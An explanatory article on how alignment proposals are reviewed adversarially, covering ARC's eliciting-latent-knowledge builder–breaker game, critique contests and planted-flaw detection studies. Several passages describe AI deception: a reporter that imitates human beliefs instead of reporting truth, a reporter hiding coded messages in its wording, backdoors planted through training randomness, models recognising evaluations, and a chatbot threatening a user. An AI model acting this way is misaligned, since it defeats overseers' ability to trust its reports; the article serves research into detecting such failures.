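# Adversarial Review of AI Alignment Proposals: Independent Critique, Debate and Red-Teaming

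## What is adversarial review of an alignment proposal?

An alignment proposal is a plan for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and the argument that it works. Adversarial review means giving the proposal to people or AI systems whose task is to find where it fails. They may criticize it separately (independent critique), argue for and against a claim in front of a judge (debate), or try to break the plan or a system built on it (red-teaming).

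In most fields, a failed experiment or a broken product eventually exposes a bad idea, and its authors revise it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* why alignment researchers cannot count on this. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does, and a dangerous system wrongly judged safe could be in use before anyone notices the mistake. Researchers therefore have to do much of the checking beforehand, on paper and on weaker systems.

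### What alignment means

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. It gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that, without anyone intending it, told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them.

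Researchers define alignment differently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces many of the disagreements to the question of what people are trying to align. The plainest definition it discusses is that an AI is aligned if it does what we want, so aligning a system means making it better at its tasks. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, instead require that the system not pursue, of its own accord, courses of action that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is able to. An assistant that makes errors in a spreadsheet fails the first standard but may meet the second. Reviewers need to know which standard a proposal uses, or they will judge it against the wrong goal.

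### The parts of a proposal

A complete proposal has four parts: a claim about a system, a procedure for training or checking it, a set of assumptions, and an argument that leads from the procedure and the assumptions to the claim. The paper by Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a good example because it states all four.

The claim is that an AI agent doing AI research inside a company will not sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. To support this claim, the developer confines the agent to a setting where a few bad outputs can do little damage, and trains it through debates in which honest answers are supposed to win. The developer then gathers evidence that the agent did not hold back during training, and keeps training it while it is in use.

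The authors' main assumptions are that the stakes are low and that someone finds a way to show that the agent did not avoid strategies that training would have rewarded. They also assume that a dishonest debater cannot win with an argument whose flaw is too laborious for either debater to find, and that the human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. "Low stakes" means that the product ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the greatest loss any single decision can cause and k is how long the system runs before retraining can correct it.

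The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which each plays its best strategy against the other.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate during use from drifting above a limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

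If any one of these claims fails, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, if ε is one in a thousand, a hundred thousand answers could still include a hundred bad ones, and only the fourth claim makes that tolerable. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines. They published the sketch partly to show which evidence is missing, and critics can start with those gaps.

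Earlier authors had tried to standardise the questions a critic should ask. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger asked of each proposal whether we would like the result if the model really did optimise for its training objective ("outer alignment"), whether training would actually produce a model that pursues that objective ("inner alignment"), whether the training would be practical, and whether the resulting system would be good enough to compete with others. According to a reader's notes on his later post "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?", Hubinger came to think that these questions were good for raising open problems but poor for showing which assumptions a proposal depends on.

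Hubinger's replacement was the "training story". The author of a proposal first describes how the model that training should produce would work inside, and explains why any model fitting that description would be safe. A single unsafe model that fits the description refutes this argument. The author then explains why the training would produce such a model and not some other one. Hubinger also wanted authors to examine what happens if each assumption is slightly wrong, since some plans would then fail harmlessly and others catastrophically.

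A safety case is closely related to an alignment proposal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) repeats the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The developer writes it, and it has four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the argument holds. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in safety-critical industries maintain the document from the start of development until they decommission the system. A safety case concerns one system in one use, whereas an alignment proposal may describe a method for systems that do not exist yet. The work of Buhl and colleagues falls between the two because it is a safety case for a hypothetical agent.

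### Five kinds of flaw

Some flaws are plain errors in the reasoning or the code. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it.

A proposal can also rest on a false or unstated assumption, which leaves its conclusion unsupported even if every step is valid. Hubinger illustrated the idea of a training story with an image classifier that would learn to recognise cats by the visual cues people use. The notes on his post mention later evidence that networks of this type use different cues.

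Researchers measure how a model behaves in tests, but they want to know how it behaves when no one is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of alignment.

A proposal can also fail in a way that none of its reviewers considered. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). An attacker can plant a hidden backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will see nothing wrong with the malicious training code.

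The remaining kind of mistake is in combining several pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each support the conclusion that a model is not scheming, and that all assume the same theory of how models behave. If, for illustration, each paper had an independent one-in-ten chance of being misleading, the probability that all ten mislead would be one in ten billion. If the one-in-ten chance instead applied to the theory they share, the probability that all ten mislead would be one in ten. Each paper may be sound given its stated uncertainty, but it is a mistake to combine them as if their errors were independent.

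These kinds of flaw overlap. The telltale file name, for example, is a coding mistake that stops the test from measuring what anyone wants. The distinction is still useful because different flaws need different reviewers. A patient reader can catch a bad inference from the text alone, but needs outside knowledge to see that an assumption is false. Someone who reads one paper at a time won't see that ten of them share a weak foundation. And if nobody considered a failure, the document has no sentence about it for a critic to object to.

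### Three ways of looking for them

In independent critique, each member of a panel of reviewers looks for flaws in the same proposal without seeing the others' comments. Whoever commissioned the reviews pools the comments and decides what to do about them. When two reviewers agree, one cannot have persuaded the other, although both may share a blind spot.

In a debate, two parties argue opposite sides of a claim, such as "this training procedure will produce an honest model", before a judge who knows less than they do. Each debater answers the other's arguments, and the judge decides who is right. Buhl and colleagues trace the idea to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and others for training AI systems: two AIs debate the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and the training rewards the AIs according to the verdict. Each side is meant to expose errors that the judge could not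 have found alone. Debate can also be used to review a document, without any training.

Red-teaming is testing a system or plan by trying to make it fail. The attackers usually work with a running system, giving it hostile inputs or putting it in awkward situations and observing what it does. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition in a 2023 US executive order, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in collaboration with the developer. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. A successful attack is hard to dispute, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has not agreed on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming. Some researchers worry that it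 can become a performance that does little to reduce risk.

| Method | Who sees what | Who answers whom | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent critique | Each reviewer sees the proposal and none of the other reviews | Nobody answers during the review | Whoever pools the comments |
| Debate | Both debaters see the proposal and each other's arguments; the judge sees the debate | Each debater answers the other | The judge, who knows less than the debaters |
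| Red-teaming | Attackers see the plan or have access to the system | The attackers act, and the system responds | Whoever set the criteria for a failure, on the evidence of the attack |

### Missed flaws and false alarms

Reviewers may miss a real flaw, or they may raise a false alarm by criticizing a flaw that isn't there. The detection rate is the share of real flaws that a reviewer or panel finds. It means little on its own, because a reviewer who objects to every sentence will miss very few flaws but give no useful guidance. False alarms waste the authors' time and can get a sound plan rejected, while a missed flaw may lead developers to release a system that they wrongly believe is safe.

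Nobody can calculate the detection rate for an ordinary proposal, because the total number of flaws is unknown. If a panel finds four flaws, there may have been four to find, or forty. Experimenters can address this by inserting errors on purpose, called planted flaws, and counting how many the reviewers find. If an experimenter plants ten errors and a reviewer returns twenty criticisms, seven of which match planted errors, the detection rate for planted flaws is 70 per cent. Somebody competent has to check the other thirteen criticisms one by one, since the original proposal may have contained mistakes of its own.

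Leike described a version of this at OpenAI called "targeted perturbations". Researchers alter a model's response to make it better or worse, then measure how accurately and how quickly people judge the two versions. If the people and the model stay the same, any difference in the scores reflects the kind of help the people received. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment closer to alignment research. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. This would produce a catalogue of the errors that each review method misses.

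Someone must think of an error to plant it, so a high score on planted flaws is weak evidence that reviewers would catch failures nobody has considered. Planting crude errors will also make reviewers look better than they are.

All three methods depend on the premise that finding a flaw is easier than producing a sound proposal. Otherwise a reviewer could judge a solution only if they could solve the problem themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if a second AI model points to a suspected bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is one. Researchers dispute how far this applies to alignment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that many alignment tasks have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of the results is systematically flawed.

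## How have alignment researchers tried to break one another's proposals?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has the most explicit method for attacking an alignment proposal on paper. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe it as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way of training an AI system, and a "breaker", who looks for a possible world in which that training would produce a bad system. One researcher can play both roles.

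Each round starts with a training strategy from the builder. The breaker responds with a test case that specifies how the AI works internally and how the people who supply its training data think. The builder says what kind of model they hope to get in that case, and the breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce instead. The builder may then object that the scenario is inconsistent, or that training would find the good model. The breaker must find another counterexample if the objection succeeds, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

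### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues work through the example of an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that no human knows how to operate them all, so an AI system does. The system relies on a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and computes what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos by how good they look, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

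But a video can look good even when the diamond is gone, because the search might find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. This is part of its "latent knowledge", the information that the model uses but its output does not reveal. If people could access that knowledge by asking "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

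The builder first proposes adding a "reporter", a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. Nobody can reliably label the hard cases, so the builder trains the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes that a reporter trained this way will keep answering truthfully when the cases get hard.

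For the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the human labellers each use a Bayes net, but with different variables. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, used to calculate how probable each value is given the observations. The predictor might track what is at every point (x, y, z) in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The builder wants a "direct translator", a reporter that finds the diamond's coordinates in the predictor's net and looks up which human category they fall under.

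The breaker's bad reporter is the "human simulator". It uses only the predicted video and the actions, infers what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
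| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters score equally well because the training data contain nothing like the last row. Let *o* be the video and actions, *z* the predictor's internal state, *H(o)* what a person concludes from *o*, and *T(z)* the answer that the predictor's state implies. People supply the labels, so every label is *H(o)*, and a reporter that computes *H(o)* makes no training errors. A reporter that computes *T(z)* makes none only if *T(z)* equals *H(o)* in every training case. If the labellers make even one mistake that the predictor does not share, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

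The breaker's objection succeeds because nothing in the proposal prevents training from producing the human simulator, even though the breaker has not proved that this would happen.

### What counts as a counterexample

Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a win for the breaker only if the breaker can argue for three things. First, the model must understand the question, which it presumably does if it can predict what people would say about the meaning of the words. Second, its answer must be clearly wrong about something concrete, which rules out disputes such as whether a smudged lens counts as tampering. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

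The test case does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real network would be much messier than a Bayes net, but argue that a predictor could plausibly reason this way about some things some of the time. They add that if a strategy fails in such a simple case, the messiness of a real network is unlikely to make it work.

They give two reasons for assuming the worst. First, they fear that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability will stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another. Any method that relies on the AI being unable to outsmart people runs this risk. Second, researchers can go through many simplified, imaginary cases quickly, without waiting for experiments. A strategy that survives these cases would then be ready for experimental testing.

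### Three repairs

The builder can try changing who supplies the labels. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and afterwards labels what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer who thinks only of 12, 17 and 90 sees no sign of tampering. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets this case wrong, unlike an honest one.

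The breaker responds by making the imitator more thorough. This reporter reasons as a tireless person would, checking for all hundred weaknesses, and it matches the operator's labels because a human devised every trick in the training data. But unlike the direct translator, it would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands, such as corrupting computer memory through an unknown property of transistors.

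If the gap lies in what people understand, the builder can use AI assistants to teach them more. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that debate and similar methods produce honest assistants, but they argue that the problem remains. An assistant able to explain everything the predictor has learned might need far more computing power to train than the predictor did. As an example, they compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that takes only a little more computing power than training the unsafe system, and this repair may not meet that condition.

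In a third attempt, the builder skips the teaching and searches for the change to the human Bayes net that gives the best predictions. The breaker replies that the best net may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen anything.

The three repairs fail for related reasons, and each failure shows the problem more precisely than the last. After the third, the researchers concluded that better data would not be enough and turned to penalties on the reporter itself, such as a penalty on its complexity. These had counterexamples too. For example, if the predictor tracks billions of particles, picking out the ones that make up the diamond could be more complicated than imitating a person.

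### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next invited outsiders to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") offered entrants between $5,000 and $50,000, and they did not have to solve the problem to win. A proposal qualified if it survived every counterexample ARC had already listed, so the breaker would have to add something new to the test case to defeat it. When ARC posted a new counterexample in the comments, later entries had to deal with that one as well.

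The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in an early round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results*, published in March 2022, reports that ARC received 197 proposals in total and awarded $274,000, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the $50,000 prize.

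ARC sorted about 90 per cent of the submissions into families by the counterexample that defeated them. Against several families, ARC assumed that imitating a human is much simpler and faster to compute than translating honestly. It then only had to describe a version of the imitator that would also pass the entrant's new test.

Some entrants noticed that an honest reporter's answers vary with what really happened even when the video stays the same, so they proposed rewarding answers that vary more. The breaker's reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video, so its answers vary but have no connection with the truth.

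A more successful family of proposals, from about half of the winners ARC listed, rewarded the reporter for answers that helped another AI with a task. A dishonest reporter can pass this test by hiding a code in its wording, or in its answers to questions humans have no firm opinion on. The better proposals removed variations in wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat these, ARC had to assume that some facts, such as events on the dark side of the moon, can vary without contradicting anything else, and that the reporter could efficiently encode its message in them. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes.

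Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to require that the reporter's answers change smoothly. For example, a thief might commit a series of thefts, each time putting a false picture in front of the camera faster than before. By the tenth theft, the picture goes up between two frames, so no viewer can see it happen. An honest reporter answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth thefts, whereas the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Honest answers would then not change smoothly either, because inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes.

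Another suggestion was to train several reporters and keep those that agree. This helps only if some of them are honest. If training favours imitation, the imitators will agree with one another.

The entries contained several tricks and counterexamples that were new to ARC. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted underestimating how much they would converge. The 197 proposals therefore amount to far fewer than 197 independent attempts. ARC also said that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made mistakes it lacked time to correct. ARC wrote the rules, supplied the counterexamples and decided which proposals survived them, and no outside judge checked its decisions.

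### When the judges disagree

The website AI-Plans, which collects alignment plans and criticisms of them, ran a contest in December 2023 in which entrants criticised published papers. The judges read the critiques without the entrants' names. They were Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the alignment researchers Ramana Kumar and Peter S. Park, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French organisation EffiSciences, and an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory. Most of them gave one mark out of ten for accuracy and another for communication, while Soares usually gave a single overall rating.

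Two of the critiques concerned an OpenAI paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Entrants calling themselves Momom2 and AIPanic praised the paper's experiments but questioned its benchmarks, especially the use of chess. An entrant called Tetraspace argued that the strong model might learn to say what its supervisor would believe, which is the same problem as ARC's human simulator.

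| Judge | Momom2 and AIPanic | Tetraspace |
|---|---|---|
| Ramana Kumar | Accuracy 9, communication 9 | Communication 5 |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | Accuracy 7, communication 7 | Accuracy 4.5, communication 4 |
| Anonymous judge | Accuracy 4, communication 6 | Accuracy 2, communication 3 |
| Nate Soares | Overall 2 | Overall 3 |

Soares marked more harshly than the other three judges, and he alone preferred Tetraspace's critique to the one by Momom2 and AIPanic. He thought the latter was wrong about chess, but his main complaint was that it was superficial and missed the questions that mattered to him, such as which of the hard problems of alignment the method might help with. Segerie wrote that he shared its analysis. The anonymous judge found it far too pessimistic, because in OpenAI's experiments the strong model had not simply copied the weak model's errors. The judge considered this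 substantial evidence against the worry about human simulators.

The judges disagreed even more about a critique of a paper on provably safe AI. According to the critique, a mathematical proof about a computer program can miss physical effects because its model of the machine leaves them out. Segerie gave the critique 8.5 for accuracy. Soares gave it 0 because he thought the right criticism was that no provable statement about a highly capable program would convince us the program was safe.

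The organisers ranked entries by the mean of all the marks. Momom2 and AIPanic's mean was (9 + 9 + 7 + 7 + 4 + 6 + 2) / 7, or about 6.3, which won them third place. This method gave judges who submitted two marks twice the weight of Soares, who submitted one. If each judge had counted equally, the mean would have been 5.75.

The contest had too few judges and critiques to measure how often experts disagree in general, and an accuracy mark is not on the same scale as an overall rating. (Conference committees, which review many more papers, also disagree, as the next section explains.) But the contest does show the risk of treating one expert's verdict as the ground truth in an experiment on reviewers. Researchers who used Kumar's marks to decide which of the two critiques was better would have reached the opposite conclusion from researchers who used Soares's. Averaging the marks would hide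 why the two disagreed. They disagreed partly about facts, such as whether the chess experiment was relevant, and partly about which problems are important. An experimenter would learn more by asking separately whether each criticism is true and whether the proposal could survive it, and by publishing the spread of the answers.

### Does the worst case throw away good plans?

In comments on the essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the researcher TurnTrout objects that each counterexample in the builder–breaker game makes the builder plan around one more speculative danger. Eventually, he argues, only contorted proposals are left, and the simple ones have been discarded without anyone testing them.

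His example also involves a diamond, which developers reward an AI for approaching. A breaker may say that the AI could come to value the reward signal itself, and conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) won't work. TurnTrout thinks the better question is which training conditions would lead the AI to value reward and which would lead it to value diamonds. He believes experiments on today's models could greatly reduce the uncertainty.

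The essay's author replies that a breaker who says an AI might manipulate its reward is pointing out that the reward alone cannot rule this out, not predicting that it will happen. The builder doesn't have to plan for the worst case and can argue that a failure is improbable, and the two can then discuss the probability. If a plan fails only when ten fair coins all land tails, the chance is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high for a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the chance would be too small to worry about. The builder may also run an experiment.

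TurnTrout accepted much of this and said his complaint was about the game as he remembered people playing it. The two still disagree about whether observations of present systems will hold for much more capable ones. The essay's author doubts that they will, and TurnTrout is more confident that they can. ARC's method is most useful if the author is right, because experiments would then give little warning. If TurnTrout is right, a breaker's objection should usually lead to an experiment before anyone abandons the plan.

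The essay also recommends treating the game as cooperative. The builder and breaker both want a plan that works, and each guards against different mistakes. A good breaker looks for the objection that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If only small technical objections remain, that is encouraging, because it suggests that the breaker found the plan plausible in outline.

### Who wants to be a breaker?

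In an online discussion of builder–breaker tournaments, one writer of alignment proposals suggested why criticism was so hard to get. In the writer's view, people have a reason to build proposals because whoever solves alignment will be famous, but refuting a proposal annoys its author and earns little credit, since everybody expects most proposals to fail. The writer had offered $1,000 to anyone who could change the writer's mind, and nobody had accepted.

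A commenter with experience in computer security disagreed, arguing that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had earned much of his standing by breaking other people's plans, and that security researchers compete openly for rewards and places on public rankings. The proposal writer thought Yudkowsky was a special case because he had staked his reputation on the claim that alignment is very hard. The $1,000 offer was on a personal profile page that few people read, so it was a poor test of whether money attracts critics. The security commenter also warned that breakers may run out of ideas and wrongly conclude that the builders have won.

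An earlier contest suggests that money is not always enough to keep people interested. The AI Alignment Prize, which rewarded alignment work in general from 2017 to 2019, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish. Its organisers named a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time as obstacles. ARC's contest drew far more entries, but it also paid mainly for building proposals, and ARC's own staff did most of the work of breaking them.

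### From forum comments to a journal

Most alignment researchers who want criticism without a contest post their work online. According to the EA Forum, the founders of the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, chose a website over a journal because they expected faster and more comprehensive peer review. In *An Alignment Journal*, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues argue that a few papers receive deep scrutiny, but work outside the most popular often gets no thorough expert review. Forum comments and votes are therefore better evidence of what readers consider important than of whether anyone has checked the details.

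The journal's organisers propose to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible scheme, a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early would earn $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early could earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats that would appear beside the authors' abstract. Reviewers would remain anonymous during the review, and the journal would normally name them if it accepted the paper. These measures respond to the complaint that critics get neither money nor credit. The organisers also plan to withhold any AI-written report from reviewers until they have submitted their own, so that it does not anchor their judgement.

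The plan has a drawback for anyone who wants to learn how proposals fail, because only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract. If reviewers find a fatal flaw and the journal rejects the paper, the discussion stays private unless the authors release it or a reviewer posts their own comments elsewhere. ARC, by contrast, published the counterexamples that defeated the entries in its contest, and later builders could use them.

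*An Alignment Journal* announced an initial focus on conceptual and theoretical work, which is the hardest kind to check by experiment. As of its latest announcement, *The Alignment Journal* had a senior editorial board of eight and two managing editors. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, list manuscripts under review on its homepage, and let researchers volunteer to review those that interest them.

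## How many flaws do reviewers find, alone and in a panel?

ARC could count the proposals it defeated but not the flaws it missed. Researchers in other fields have measured detection rates by planting flaws in medical papers, grant proposals and worked solutions to exam questions. Their results are only a rough guide to how well reviewers would find flaws in alignment proposals.

### One human reviewer

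*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) reports a randomised trial at a general medical journal. The researchers took a paper that the journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. Some reviewers knew who had written the paper and some did not, and some had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on two weaknesses on average, or about a quarter. Detection did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including one that did not know it was in an experiment. However, hiding the authors' names halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection.

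Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They randomly assigned the reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later essay critical of peer review. On the first paper, which they read before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29 per cent). They found 30 per cent on the second and 33 per cent on the third.

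The training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

The planted error that reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how investigators assign patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had found this error, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors, particularly errors about a study's context.

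These rates may understate what the reviewers noticed, because two fatal errors are enough to reject a paper, and a reviewer who has found them has little reason to list the rest. But this cannot explain every omission, since the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several experiments of this kind no reviewer found every error, and some found none.

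### One AI reviewer

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted flaws in six real applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. They devised 42 kinds of flaw, such as inflating the budget, removing key staff, shortening the timetable or deleting explanations of abbreviations. Because the applications were confidential, the researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model they could run on their own machines.

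The model reviewed the whole application in a single pass, reviewed it one group of related sections at a time, or acted as a "council" of five characters, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. Each character wrote a review and ranked the others' anonymised reviews, and a chair then combined the reviews. Three other AI models decided by majority vote whether a review had criticised the planted damage.

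The reviews caught 21 per cent of the planted flaws overall. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts and leave out cases in which the judges gave only partial credit.

| What the researchers damaged | Single pass | Section by section | Council of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the funding call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% | 14% |
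| Expected impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Competence of the team | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |

Reading section by section worked best in every category. A single pass often covered more than 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and models reason less well over texts that long. The section-by-section reviews were also more consistent. About half the variation in their scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14 per cent for a single pass and 11 per cent for the council. They were harsher too, by about 1.2 points on a six-point scale.

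The model never detected a missing explanation of an abbreviation, perhaps because it could infer the meaning from context. Its better results on fit to the funding call may be partly an artefact, because the researchers altered the call rather than the application, and the model's training data probably included many similar calls. Six computer-science applications and one small model are also too few for a general estimate, and a more capable model might find many more flaws.

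More capable models did better on shorter texts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five collections of worked solutions and arguments in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with experts' notes on what was wrong with the flawed ones. Models from 2024 and 2025 had to say whether a text was correct or flawed, and then name the flaw.

Naming the flaw was usually harder than telling that an argument was flawed. In one collection of arguments about whether a computer program does what it should, the best model scored 0.97 out of 1 at telling sound arguments from flawed ones, but it named the actual fault in only 77 per cent of the flawed arguments. Human experts named it in 60 per cent. On graduate-level science problems, the best model named the first error in 69 per cent of the flawed solutions. When the researchers also gave OpenAI's o3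 the correct solution, it named the error in 79 per cent, so some errors could be found only with the right answer available.

Recchia and colleagues also looked separately at arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40 per cent of these cases, and the human experts in 26 per cent. An alignment proposal can likewise give a wrong argument for a training method that works. A reviewer who checks only whether the conclusion is plausible will miss the flaw, and the argument may fail when someone applies it to the next system.

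The gap between 21 per cent in one experiment and 69 per cent or more in the other comes partly from the difference between the tasks. A reviewer of a short solution has to decide whether it contains an error, and there is usually only one to find. With a long proposal, the reviewer has to decide where to look, and can fill a review with reasonable comments without mentioning the planted flaw. An alignment proposal is usually more like the grant application than the short solution.

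### What a panel adds

If one reviewer finds about 30 per cent of the flaws, the obvious remedy is to ask several. Suppose each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding a given flaw, and one reviewer's success tells us nothing about another's. Each reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, so two reviewers both miss it with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The panel therefore finds it with probability

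1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.3 and five reviewers, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Ten reviewers would find 97 per cent.

But this calculation treats every flaw as equally hard to find. Suppose half the flaws are easy, with *p* = 0.55, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.05. A single reviewer still finds 30 per cent on average, so an experimenter who looked only at that average could not tell the two cases apart. The panel, however, finds a much smaller share of the flaws than it would if all were equally hard.

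| Reviewers | All flaws equally hard | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Easy and hard together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 91% | 14% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 98% | 23% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 82% |

Five reviewers find nearly all the easy flaws but only 23 per cent of the hard ones, which makes 60 per cent overall. Additional reviewers mostly find the same easy flaws again. A panel would need 45 reviewers to have a 90 per cent chance of finding any particular hard flaw. The mixed case is also more realistic, since the *BMJ*'s reviewers found biased randomisation far more often than most other errors, and Thorne and colleagues' model did much better on funding than on clarity.

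Thorne and colleagues' council fell far short of the formula's prediction. A single pass scored 0.17 on their measure, which gives half credit for partly identifying a flaw. Five independent reviewers at that level would find 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61 per cent, of the flaws. The council also scored 0.17, although it used far more computing power.

Two features of the council probably explain this. All five characters were the same model with different instructions, so they had the same gaps in knowledge. And the chair gave less weight to unusual comments, whereas the formula assumes that whoever pools the reviews keeps every real flaw that anyone found. A flaw that only the methodological sceptic noticed would look like an unusual comment. (Whether reviewers should also confer is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

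### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between the flaws two reviewers find gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws and reviewer B finds 10, and they have 4 in common. B found 4 of A's 12 flaws, or one in three. If B was just as likely to find the flaws that A missed, then B's 10 flaws are about a third of all there are, and the total is about 30. In symbols, the estimate is

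*N* = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / shared flaws = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30.

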